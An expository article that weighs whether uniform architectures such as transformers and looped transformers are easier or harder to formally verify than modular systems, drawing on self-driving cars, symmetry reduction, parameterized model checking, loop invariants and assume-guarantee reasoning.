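# Does architectural uniformity make AI systems easier or harder to verify?

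## The two claims, and what it means to verify an AI system

Verifying a system means establishing that it meets a stated specification in every case the specification covers. Engineers do this routinely for integrated circuits and for some software. It is much harder for AI systems, and people who work on them disagree about which designs make it hardest. Some hold that a system assembled from many kinds of parts (neural networks, planners, ordinary program code) is hard to analyze formally, because no single method covers all the parts and because properties proved for the parts may not hold for the whole. Others hold that a single large neural network is harder to analyze, because it has no parts with specified functions and so an analyst has to analyze the whole network at once.

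Self-driving cars come in both designs. Suppose a car must brake for a pedestrian. In the end-to-end design, one neural network turns camera pixels into steering and braking commands. In the mixed design, a network turns the pixels into a list of objects with positions and speeds, a planner chooses a path around them, and ordinary code checks that path against the car's stopping distance before letting the command through. The end-to-end network is monolithic, meaning it has no internal interface where anyone has specified what a part must do. The mixed design is modular, because its parts interact only through known interfaces, and heterogeneous, because the parts are of different kinds.

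Tesla gave up its modular design for a single network. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, recalls in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that explicit modules were much easier to debug, but that writing human values into code proved very difficult. He also favors a single network because the training signal runs from the controls back to the sensors and tunes everything together, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

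Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, has only partly adopted a uniform architecture. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) dismisses the industry's early collections of specialised modules as "modular spaghetti" and recommends a few large models instead. But the company stops short of using a single network, arguing that it is hard to see how such a network reaches its decisions. It has added a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This layer is itself partly AI, so it also needs verifying. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would also benefit it commercially, because it has a head start.

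A system can be both modular and end-to-end. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that engineers can train a system of several modules this way. For verification, what the modules pass to each other matters more than these labels. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's components exchange learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training, and also produce explicit objects and road features. An engineer who knows what was in a scene can check the list of objects for omissions, but can't check an embedding in a comparable way, even when the boundary between the modules is just as definite.

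### Specifications and verifiers

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) represents a specification for a neural network N as a pair (Φ, Ψ), where Φ is a condition on the input and Ψ is a condition on the output. The network meets the specification if Ψ(N(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies Φ.

For the braking car, Φ might cover every scene with a pedestrian less than thirty metres ahead, and Ψ might demand a certain braking force. Ψ is easy to write down, but Φ is hard because nobody has a formula that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one. The number of possible inputs adds to the difficulty, since there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. The computer scientists Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry think it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to specify perception formally, whether or not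 the perceiving component is a neural network. They suggest starting from the behaviour of the whole car, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object, and working back to what the vision component has to deliver.

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network meets a specification. Usually it searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies Φ and violates Ψ. If the verifier can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. Testing differs from verification because it checks one input at a time, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) stresses.

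A verifier may answer true, false or unknown. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it eventually settles every property it is given. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Suppose a program instead searches for counterexamples for an hour and answers "true" if it finds none. It will never reject a true property, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) observes of such searches, but it is unsound because it may have missed a counterexample. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute bounds that are certain to contain every possible output but usually contain some impossible ones too, which leads to false alarms.

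Soundness also depends on whether the proof covers the network as it runs on hardware. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about a network as a function on real numbers may not hold when the network runs on a chip, because the chip rounds each result and the order of additions can change the answer.

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same label to every input x within a small distance ε of x₀ (‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε). Under the most common measure of distance, every pixel of an image can change by up to ε. The definition avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian because it starts from a single picture that somebody has already labelled, but it does not cover pictures farther than ε from that one.

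Control systems often need a stronger property, called global robustness. Whenever two inputs in a region lie within ε of each other, their outputs may differ by at most δ. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar readings should always produce similar commands. To check this property, the verifier must reason about two runs of the network at once, with both inputs free to vary.

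### Four grades of assurance

People call AI systems "verified" or "safe" on evidence of very different reach.

A proof over all inputs covers every input in the region that the specification names, such as every pair of readings a cruise controller could receive. A certified bound near one input covers only a small ball around that input, so even a thousand such bounds leave the inputs between the balls unchecked.

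A statistical test gives a level of confidence in a failure rate under the conditions of the test. Rarer failures take more testing. If a car has p fatal crashes per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is roughly e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than p, a tester needs enough failure-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%, which is about 3/p. For the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, RAND, a research institute, calculated 275 million failure-free miles. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes the RAND passage, which adds that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. More common failures need far less testing. RAND gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers in 2013, for which the same formula gives about 3.9 million miles without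 an injury.

Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. This record is strong evidence about the safety of the cars that drove those miles, but it is less clear how far it applies to next month's software. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update could invalidate earlier experience.

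Evidence about internal mechanism comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations its weights carry out. Researchers might find that a particular pattern of internal numbers appears whenever a pedestrian is in view and that erasing the pattern stops the car from braking. Such a finding can be evidence about how the car will behave in situations nobody has tested, but it can also mislead. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes this danger in tools that put a model's internal state into words. Such a tool may report that the model was reasoning about being evaluated when nothing in that state encodes such a thought.

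The grades of verification differ in what they cover, but coverage is a poor guide to importance. An engineer can clip a system's output to guarantee that its steering command never exceeds forty degrees for any input, but this does little to protect pedestrians. A road test may be more useful, even with a wide margin of error.

### Transformers and compound systems

The monolith in question is nearly always a transformer, the design behind large language models and, increasingly, driving systems. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part computes how much weight to give other tokens, then updates each token's vector using a weighted sum of their contributions. The feed-forward part then processes each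 token's vector separately.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that, leaving aside a rescaling step, a layer carries out

h ← h + attention(h), and then h ← h + feedforward(h).

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The weights are the numbers that determine what attention and the feed-forward part compute. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The architecture is uniform because every layer is the same kind of block, though each has its own weights. The block's form reveals little about what any particular layer does, since nearly all of a network's function comes from training.

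A compound AI system is an application that combines several model calls with tools, retrieval or other code. One example is an assistant that looks up documents, has a model draft an answer and runs a program to check the figures. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes a more ambitious system in *The Open Agency Model*. For large tasks, such as building a factory, some models would generate plans, others would criticise them, and separate agents would carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps, with people directing the process. He prefers this to a single opaque agent because the planning models must output their plans in a form that other components and, with some caveats, people can read. He adds that his model describes roles, and that large and highly capable models could fill any or all of them. The same transformer could fill every role, so a modular system need not be heterogeneous.

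### The case against mixed systems

The argument that heterogeneous, modular systems resist formal analysis has two premises:

- M1. Each kind of part needs its own method of analysis, and the available tools cover few combinations.
- M2. Guarantees for the parts do not add up to a guarantee for the whole.

A small industrial case illustrates M1. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) concerns a program that sorts anomalies. The program processes the data into histograms, among other things, then classifies the anomalies using fixed thresholds and two neural networks. The verification used Marabou, a tool that checks linear properties of neural networks, and covered only the two networks. These take histograms as input, so a certificate for them means that a slightly different histogram receives the same label. How much a small change in the raw data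 can alter the histogram depends on the processing code, which Marabou did not examine. Tools for analysing ordinary code exist, but M1 concerns the lack of a method that follows a property from one kind of part into the next.

Verification also faces a theoretical difficulty. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry note that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system that combines discrete switching with continuous motion will reach a given state, even if the system is simple and linear. This rules out a universal method, though a proof for a particular car may still be possible.

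Roman Leventov (2023) is the clearest advocate of M2. In *AGI will be made of heterogeneous components*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 27 December 2023, he predicts that general AI will combine about five core types of neural block with a few dozen classical algorithms and a dozen or two tools, such as physics simulators and theorem provers. He describes Drexler's proposal the same way, and argues that showing each component to be aligned (that is, to pursue what its designers intend) and interpretable does not show that the whole system is. His reasons, given in a reply to Drexler earlier that year, are that a system can have properties that none of its components has, much as a company of decent people can behave badly, and that analysts who have interpreted every component must still interpret the system.

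The examples of companies and markets show that good parts can make a bad whole, but not that they usually do, or that nobody could rule it out in advance. A self-driving car, for example, might have a vision network that provably reports every pedestrian within 40 metres, and braking code that provably stops the car in time for any pedestrian reported at 60 metres or more. Both guarantees are true, but the car can still hit a pedestrian it first detects at 40 metres. Engineers can catch this mismatch by writing each guarantee as a contract that states what a part guarantees about its outputs, given what it may assume about its inputs. The braking contract would assume detection at 60 metres or more, which the vision contract does not guarantee. When the contracts do fit, assume-guarantee reasoning combines them into a proof about the whole system. So M2 is right about guarantees that were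 written without regard to one another. Whether it holds more widely depends on whether engineers can write a contract for every part, including the vision network.

In the discussion under his post, Leventov prefers compartments that communicate through narrow channels, such as human language or fixed protocols, to ones that freely exchange raw activations, because he expects this to make intelligence more robust. He does not conclude that designers should avoid mixed systems.

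### The case against monoliths

The opposing argument, that a single large trained network resists analysis more, also has two premises:

- T1. The cost of verification grows with the amount that an analyst must treat at once.
- T2. A trained transformer offers no interface with a stated duty at which to divide it.

The reason for T1 is a network's non-linear units. A common kind, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the sign of its input is uncertain, an exact analysis must consider two cases, so n such units give up to 2^n combinations. Sixty uncertain units give up to about 10^18. If an analyst could cut the network into two halves with thirty of these units each, and knew what condition held at the cut, each half would have at most about 10^9 combinations. Real verifiers avoid most of these cases, so the figures are upper limits, but size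 still matters. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) links the worst-case amount of computation to the number of non-linearities and describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge.

Cutting the network in two requires something to prove at the cut, and T2 concerns this requirement. Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University who spent his first twenty years of research in formal methods, makes the argument most bluntly. *Does current AI represent a dead end?* starts from compositionality, the principle that a system can be understood from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Compositionality lets engineers verify components separately and reuse the results. In his view, large neural networks have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what they do, so there is nothing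 to verify separately. That leaves testing the whole system, which he compares to a drop in the ocean. Testers cannot try every input because there are far too many, and they cannot measure how much of the system a set of tests has exercised because every computation involves the entire network. If a model's answers vary from run to run, one correct answer shows only that the model is able to give it.

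Part of this is overstated. Marabou and similar tools can prove properties of networks that have no modules, provided the networks are small enough. The lack of modules means that proof takes more computation, but it doesn't make proof impossible. A transformer also has internal boundaries, since the residual stream after each layer is a list of numbers that anyone with access to the model can read. But there is no statement of what those numbers must satisfy for the later layers to work properly. Boiten assumes that training leaves no such structure to find, which is an empirical claim that interpretability research tests.

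Boiten does not object to neural networks as such. He accepts current AI as a component with a limited scope where the surrounding system can reliably detect its errors. He would welcome compositional approaches to neural networks, though they look hard to him, and he hopes for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods. His remedy is therefore a mixed system, the kind that M1 and M2 are about.

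All four premises can be true together, since a mixed system and a monolith can each be hard to verify for its own reasons. The dispute is over which is harder, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry identify an obstacle that both designs share. They argue that compositional reasoning is essential for applying formal methods to large systems, but that it requires a formal specification for each component, which a perception component may never have. Neither a boundary around the vision network nor one between two layers of a transformer supplies that specification. Seshia and colleagues propose inferring the missing conditions from the requirements on the whole system and developing compositional methods that can work with incomplete specifications.

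## What uniformity means, and when repetition shortens a proof

People who call a transformer uniform may have any of four properties in mind, and a system can have one without the others.

- A *uniform* system repeats one kind of block.
- A *weight-tied* system reuses the same weights, so that the same computation runs several times.
- A *monolithic* system, like the end-to-end driving network, has no internal interface with a stated duty.
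- A *fully learned* system has no part whose behaviour a programmer wrote by hand.

The two arguments about verification depend on different properties. M1 (the premise that each kind of part needs its own method of analysis) is about a lack of uniformity, while T2 (the premise that a transformer has no point at which it can be divided) is about being monolithic. Neither premise is about shared weights, yet repetition shortens a proof mainly when the repeated parts are identical, not just alike in design.

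### Six test cases

An ordinary transformer is uniform, monolithic and fully learned, but its layers do not share weights. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares a standard model, Qwen3.6-27B, with two looped ones. The standard model has 64 layers, and each layer applies its own weights at every position in the text, so even this model repeats the same operations across positions.

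A looped transformer also repeats itself in depth. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) defines one as a loop unit u, made of p layers, that acts L times on the residual stream h. Leaving out the stored results from earlier tokens, which each loop can also read, the rule is

h ← u(h), repeated L times.

Written out in full, this is a transformer of pL layers in which the same p layers repeat L times. Wang and Reid's two looped models differ in how much they repeat. Ouro runs all 48 of its layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Huginn runs two layers once, loops a core of four layers, and then runs two more layers once. With sixteen loops, it has an effective depth of 68 but only eight distinct layers.

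Some recent language models are hybrids that replace part of the attention with state-space blocks. A state-space block processes the text in order and updates a fixed-size running summary, whereas attention uses every earlier token directly. A hybrid is less uniform than a transformer, so a verifier needs methods for both kinds of block, although an ordinary transformer block already combines several different operations. A hybrid is also just as monolithic as a transformer, because nobody has specified what either kind of block must provide to the next.

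A mixture-of-experts model is less modular than it looks, and for the purposes of T2 it is still a monolith. In each layer, a learned router sends each token to a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts. The boundaries between experts are definite, but each expert's function is learned in training, and no contract specifies which tokens it must handle or what it must return.

A fleet of robotaxis running the same software is both uniform and modular. Every copy has the same code and weights, and the copies affect one another only through their movements on the road and any messages they exchange. If an engineer can write a contract for one car, the same contract applies to all of them. So uniformity is compatible with modularity and can reduce the work needed to achieve it.

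Finally, a language model may call a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs or checks them. The combined system has none of the four properties. The parts of a mixed system can also differ greatly in how well they are specified. Here, the prover has an exact specification, which is that any statement whose proof it accepts must follow from the axioms, but the language model has no comparable one.

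| System | Uniform | Weight-tied | Monolithic | Fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Yes | Across positions | Yes | Yes |
| Looped transformer | Yes | Across positions and loops | Yes | Yes |
| Attention and state-space hybrid | Two kinds of block | Across positions | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Yes | Across positions | Yes | Yes |
| Fleet of identical programs | Yes | Across copies | No | Depends on the program |
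| Language model with theorem prover | No | Only inside the language model | No | No |

### Symmetry reduction

The clearest formal result in favour of repetition comes from model checking, in which a program explores every state that a finite model of a system can reach and looks for violations of the specification. The main obstacle is that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of processes (running copies of programs), which often makes full verification impossible, as Miller, Donaldson and Calder note in *Symmetry in Temporal Logic Model Checking*.

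Suppose ten copies of a program share a printer, and each copy is idle, waiting or printing. Together they have 3^10 = 59,049 joint states. If the copies are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters. A joint state then reduces to three counts that add up to ten, such as seven idle, two waiting and one printing. There are (12 × 11)/2 = 66 such triples. Twenty copies would have about 3.5 billion joint states but only 231 triples.

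Emerson and Sistla (1996), in *Symmetry and Model Checking*, worked out when it is safe to merge states in this way. A permutation of the processes is a symmetry of the system if, whenever the system can go from state s to state t, it can also go from the permuted s to the permuted t. The method merges all the states that these symmetries turn into one another. Every path through the original states then has a matching path through the merged states, and vice versa. When n processes are all interchangeable and have l states each, merging reduces the number of system states from the order of l^n to the order of n^l.

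The specification needs the same symmetry as the system. "No two copies print at once" means the same thing however the copies swap places, but "copy 1 prints before copy 2" doesn't, so the model checker has to track those two copies separately and can merge only the other eight. That leaves 3 × 3 × 45 = 405 states, more than 66 but far fewer than 59,049. When a specification is complicated and has little symmetry, Emerson and Sistla suggest splitting it into smaller formulas and checking each separately.

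The saving also depends on how the processes are connected. If the ten copies form a one-way ring, each passing messages to the next, then swapping two of them changes which copy sends to which. Only rotations of the whole ring preserve the moves, and treating rotated states as the same leaves 5,934 distinct states. The programs are still identical, but the saving falls from a factor of about 900 to about 10.

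When a network's processes are alike but its overall symmetry is too weak to help, as in a ring, modular reasoning can recover some of the lost savings. Namjoshi and Trefler (2018) show in *Symmetry Reduction for the Local Mu-Calculus* that, for properties that concern only a process and its neighbours, checking one representative of each kind of neighbourhood is enough. In a ring of identical processes, every neighbourhood looks the same, so only one needs checking. Emerson and Trefler also extend symmetry reduction to systems whose processes are almost interchangeable, by allowing some moves to break the symmetry.

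### One proof for any number of copies

Symmetry reduction works on a fixed number of processes, but a fleet operator would rather have one proof that still holds after the fleet grows. Parameterized verification aims to provide such proofs. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, define the problem as deciding whether a given program, running on a family of communication networks such as rings, meets its specification at every size n. A model checker can decide this for any single size, because each has finitely many states, but checking sizes one at a time never covers them all.

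Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm solves this problem in general. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) points out that the result holds even when every process follows a finite-state program.

*Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) sketches a short proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether some number of copies running together can reach a given state. The proof uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. A small program can simulate one cell by storing its symbol, whether the machine's head is on it and, if so, the machine's internal state. A row of N copies, each exchanging messages with its left and right neighbours, then simulates the machine for as long as it stays within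 N cells. If the machine accepts its input, it does so using finitely many cells, and a long enough row therefore reaches the accepting state. If it never accepts, no row does. An algorithm that could decide whether some row reaches that state could also decide whether any given Turing machine accepts its input, which no algorithm can do.

The copies in this proof are not quite identical, because each needs an identity, in this case its place in the row, to send a message to its right-hand neighbour. Esparza shows that if the processes are instead anonymous and broadcast their messages to all the others, an algorithm can decide whether any of them ever reaches a given unsafe state, however many processes there are. Making the copies more uniform therefore makes an otherwise undecidable problem decidable.

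But verification that is possible may still be far from practical. For broadcasting processes, the worst-case running time grows faster than any primitive recursive function, a class that includes towers of exponentials. If the processes communicate through a shared memory that only one process can lock at a time, the problem is complete for exponential space, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

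Some systems have a cutoff, a number c such that a property holds at every size if it holds for systems of up to c processes. The best-known cutoffs are for rings in which processes take turns by passing a token. Kedar Namjoshi and Allen Emerson found cutoffs between 2 and 5 for these rings, according to Bloem and colleagues. The cutoff depends on the specification but not on the program the processes run. Checking rings of at most five processes can therefore show whether a property holds for a ring of five million. But if the token carries a value that processes can change, the problem becomes undecidable again, even in a one-way ring.

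Cutoffs also exist for processes whose moves depend on one another's states. If a program has q local states and some of its moves require at least one other process to be in a particular state, the cutoff is q + 2, so a three-state program needs checking only up to five copies. If the moves instead require all the other processes to be in particular states, the cutoff is 2q + 1, under some further conditions. The general problem is undecidable for programs that use both kinds of rule.

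Without a theorem of this kind, checking small systems can miss behaviour that appears only in larger ones. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) describes a program in which no process can reach a certain state until at least sixteen copies run together, so checking every size up to fifteen would not reveal it. Any system and safety property have a cutoff, but it may be far too large to use. More complex specifications may have none. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) gives a family of networks and a process that together have no cutoff for one class of specifications.

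Researchers are still working out which networks allow a practical proof. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026), for instance, finds that for processes arranged in a tree, limiting the number of communication phases reduces the complexity of verification to exponential or doubly exponential space.

These methods would apply most directly to AI in fleets and teams of copies. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) gives a sound and complete procedure for finding a cutoff in one class of multi-agent systems, although a cutoff may not exist. Like the other methods, it starts from a precise description of what each agent can do. To use it for robotaxis, somebody would first have to prove that the neural network driving each car stays within such a description. A cutoff, if one exists, could then extend the result from a few cars to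 thousands, but it would not make a single car easier to verify.

### What transformers can reuse

Symmetry reduction does not apply to a transformer's layers, even though they share the same structure. Swapping layers 10 and 40 of a trained model generally produces a different function, because the two layers have different weights. Tying the weights doesn't make the technique useful either. Symmetry reduction saves work by merging the joint states of processes that exist side by side, whereas a model with tied weights passes a single state through the same layers repeatedly.

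Positions in the text are a closer match, because the model applies the same weights at every position and the number of positions varies with the length of the input. A proof about inputs of every length therefore resembles a proof about any number of processes. Transformers usually add information about each token's position, which works much like the identities in Esparza's proof because it lets the same weights do different things at different positions.

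*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, transformers that read a whole sequence and accept or reject it. It proves that no algorithm can decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one input, for a class of encoders with sufficiently expressive position information and attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring tokens. This rules out an automatic method that is both sound and complete for inputs of every length, but incomplete methods remain possible.

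The problem becomes decidable if either the input length is limited or the arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, as it does on real chips. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem remains hard in both cases. With fixed-width arithmetic and arbitrary position information, for example, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. For deployed models, the amount of computation required therefore matters more than the undecidability result.

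Repetition across positions can also help an analyst. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, show that a recurrent network, which applies the same update to each token in turn, can compute attention exactly. It needs only two running totals, the sum of the attention weights and the weighted sum of what the tokens contribute. They then approximate the recurrent network by a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that assigns a number to each string. There are well-understood methods for combining automata and testing whether two are equivalent.

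So far the construction covers only a single attention layer. Building the automaton requires running the network on all strings up to a chosen length and on their combinations, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 1.25 × 10^14 strings of just three tokens. For models whose weights are secret, Agarwal and colleagues propose testing whether a model's outputs are close to those of some automaton, which gives statistical confidence but not a proof over all inputs.

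### Proving something once for every loop

Looped transformers allow proof by induction. Let C be a set of possible values of the residual stream. If the starting value lies in C, and one run of the loop unit takes every value in C to a value in C, then the stream is still in C after any number of loops. Membership in C is then called an invariant. It is a contract whose assumption and guarantee are the same, so each run of the loop unit guarantees what the next run assumes. An analyst who checked Ouro this way would have to analyse 48 layers instead of 192. A verifier that writes out the loop would still have to analyse all 192, as it would for an ordinary transformer of that depth.

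Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, built such a guarantee into a small looped transformer that solves sudokus and mazes. Without some control, the numbers in a looped model can grow at every pass. Their model scales down the residual stream and mixes the encoded puzzle x back in after each loop. Write zᵢ for the state after i loops, c for the largest output that attention or the feed-forward part can produce, and α for the factor that shrinks the state between loops. The scaling ensures that

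‖zᵢ₊₁‖ ≤ a‖zᵢ‖ + (1 − a)B, where B = ‖x‖ + αc

and a is a fixed number, at least 0 and less than 1. The right-hand side is a weighted average of ‖zᵢ‖ and B. If the current state is no larger than B, the next one can't be either, and a state that starts out larger gets pulled back towards B. The argument covers every puzzle and any number of loops. But the guarantee is a modest one, like the limit on a car's steering angle. It prevents runaway numbers without showing that the model solves any sudoku correctly.

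A stronger condition would determine where the loop ends up. If the loop unit u always multiplies the distance between two states by at most some fixed factor below 1, it is a contraction, and repeating it leads to a single fixed point, a state that the loop leaves unchanged. With a factor of one half, twenty loops shrink any initial difference to about a millionth of its size. An analyst could then reason about the one state z that satisfies z = u(z) instead of the individual loops.

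Verifiers already do this for equilibrium networks, which compute a fixed point instead of passing data through a set number of layers. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) analyzes equilibrium networks designed to guarantee a unique fixed point. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (2023) represents the values at equilibrium with symbols, so its analysis doesn't need to follow the iterations.

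Movahedi and colleagues prove that their looped transformer converges to a unique fixed point if each pass through the loop shrinks the differences between states enough. They report that training does not guarantee this shrinkage and that the model oscillates on some inputs. Taking smaller steps often stops the oscillation, but the theorem behind this remedy applies only near a fixed point. Forcing every loop to shrink differences strongly would limit what the model can compute.

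*Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) explains that, for trained networks, researchers usually check only whether a supposed fixed point attracts nearby states. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that each layer in the loop of a looped language model often reaches its own steady state. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to prove convergence, but the researchers observed it only on the inputs they tried.

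Invariants about the answer are harder to find, because a model that uses the same weights in every loop can still take a different step each time. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes a task in which every node of a graph points to one successor and the model must name the node eight steps from a given start. The researchers trained one model with eight loops and another with six. The six-loop model covers eight steps in six loops, so it cannot satisfy the simple invariant that after k loops the model has found the node k steps along. Predictions read out after each loop showed that the models could reach the same answer by different routes. The predictions did eventually stay on the right answer, even when the models ran for extra loops.

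Sometimes theory identifies what the loop should be doing. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Gatmiry and colleagues about looped transformers that fit a regression to examples in the prompt. With the weights that minimise the training error, each pass through the loop performs a step of a form of gradient descent, a standard method that reduces error gradually. An analyst could use the existing mathematics of gradient descent to prove that such a loop converges. For a trained model, the analyst would also have to show that training had found those weights, or weights close enough for the proof to hold.

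In general, weight-tying alone can't make verification easy. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) notes that a weight-tied network can represent any deep network of the same depth, with a linear increase in width. The repeated block can hold all the original layers side by side and pass the data from one to the next on each loop. A method that could verify every weight-tied network efficiently could therefore verify every deep network almost as efficiently. In this construction, checking one run of the block means checking all the original layers, so induction saves little work. It saves much more when the repeated block is much simpler than the whole computation. Huginn's four-layer core is more promising in this respect than Ouro's 48-layer stack, but Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters in only eight distinct layers, so even its core is a very large network to verify.

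## Proving a system correct part by part

A loop needs only one contract because every pass runs the same block. When a system's parts differ, engineers need a contract for each part, and the contracts have to fit together. M2, the premise that guarantees for the parts do not add up to a guarantee for the whole, amounts to a claim that combining contracts usually fails. Work on concurrent programs and computer chips shows when it succeeds, and more recent work applies the same methods to systems that contain a neural network.

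### The assume-guarantee rule

The maximum number of states a system can have is the product of the number of states in each part. Two parts with 10,000 and 100,000 states can have up to a billion joint states, and a third part with 1,000 states raises the limit to a trillion. Researchers call this the state explosion problem.

Assume-guarantee reasoning gets around it by never building the joint states. Suppose a system consists of two parts, X and Y, and an engineer wants to prove that it has property P. The engineer looks for an assumption A that passes two checks:

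- Check on X: any system that contains X and satisfies A also satisfies P.
- Check on Y: Y satisfies A, whatever surrounds it.

If both checks succeed, X and Y together satisfy P, because Y still satisfies A when it runs beside X, so the assumption in X's check holds. In the braking car, X could be the braking code and Y the vision network. P could then be that the car stops in time, and A that the network reports every pedestrian at 60 metres or more.

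For a model checker, A is a small machine that describes which sequences of actions may cross the interface between X and Y. Suppose A has 50 states, X has 10,000 and Y has 100,000. Ignoring the few states needed to track P, the check on X covers at most 500,000 joint states and the check on Y at most 5 million, which together is less than a hundredth of the original billion.

The saving disappears if A is large. If A has more than 10,000 states, the check on Y alone could involve over a billion joint states. A suitable assumption exists whenever P holds, because a copy of Y always works, but that copy has 100,000 states and saves nothing. The method therefore helps only when X depends on a small part of what Y does.

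### Learning the assumption automatically

For a long time engineers had to write A by hand, which was difficult and kept the method from spreading. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) automated this step using L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for reconstructing an unknown finite-state machine. L* relies on answers to two kinds of question, whether the machine accepts a particular sequence and whether a proposed machine is the right one. Here a model checker supplies the answers, and the unknown machine is the weakest assumption, which allows exactly the sequences of interface actions under which X satisfies P.

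Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) work through a small example in *Learning to divide and conquer*. A sender, X, takes in an item, sends it to a receiver, Y, and waits for an acknowledgement. Y outputs the item and then acknowledges it. The property P requires inputs and outputs to alternate, beginning with an input. The assumption concerns the send, output and acknowledge actions.

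L* begins by testing short sequences. An output on its own violates P because nothing has come in yet, so the assumption must forbid it. A send or an acknowledgement on its own does not violate P. The simplest machine that fits these results allows any number of sends and acknowledgements but no outputs. The model checker then checks the sender under this assumption and finds a violation in which an item comes in, the sender sends it, an acknowledgement arrives, and a new item comes in before the first has gone out. L* uses this counterexample to build a machine with two states, which allows an output but not an acknowledgement after the first send. The sender and receiver now both pass their checks, which proves P with the second assumption.

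If the receiver had failed, the cause would have been either a real violation of P or an assumption stricter than necessary. The model checker tells these apart by running the receiver's failing sequence against the sender. If P fails, the model checker has found a real bug, and if P holds, L* loosens the assumption and tries again.

The procedure always finishes with a correct answer. Each guess has more states than the one before, and if the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses. But n can be large, and the procedure does not reduce it.

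### How circular reasoning goes wrong

The rule above requires Y to satisfy A unconditionally, but real parts often depend on each other. Engineers may therefore prove X correct by assuming that Y is, and Y correct by assuming that X is. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, by Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, describes how this circular reasoning misleads engineers who verify chips.

In one of their examples, a module here called the driver sets a wire f, and another, here called the copier, copies f onto a wire g without delay. An engineer wants to prove that both wires are always on. To check the copier, the engineer assumes that f is on. The copier passes, since g will then be on too. The copier also guarantees that g is off whenever f is off. To check the driver, the engineer assumes this guarantee and that g is on. Together these imply that f is on, so the driver passes whatever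 it does. Both modules therefore pass even if the driver switches f off, which turns g off too.

Engineers can avoid this circularity by making each part's guarantee at step n depend only on guarantees at earlier steps. No guarantee can then be the first to fail, and the argument becomes an ordinary induction. A rule by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan also lets guarantees depend on one another within the same step, provided that the engineer can put them in an order without loops. Maintaining this order is burdensome when there are many properties, so engineers often use a simpler rule that doesn't require one. The simpler rule is unsound for properties that require something to happen eventually, such as a request getting an answer, and in some corner cases for properties that require something never to happen.

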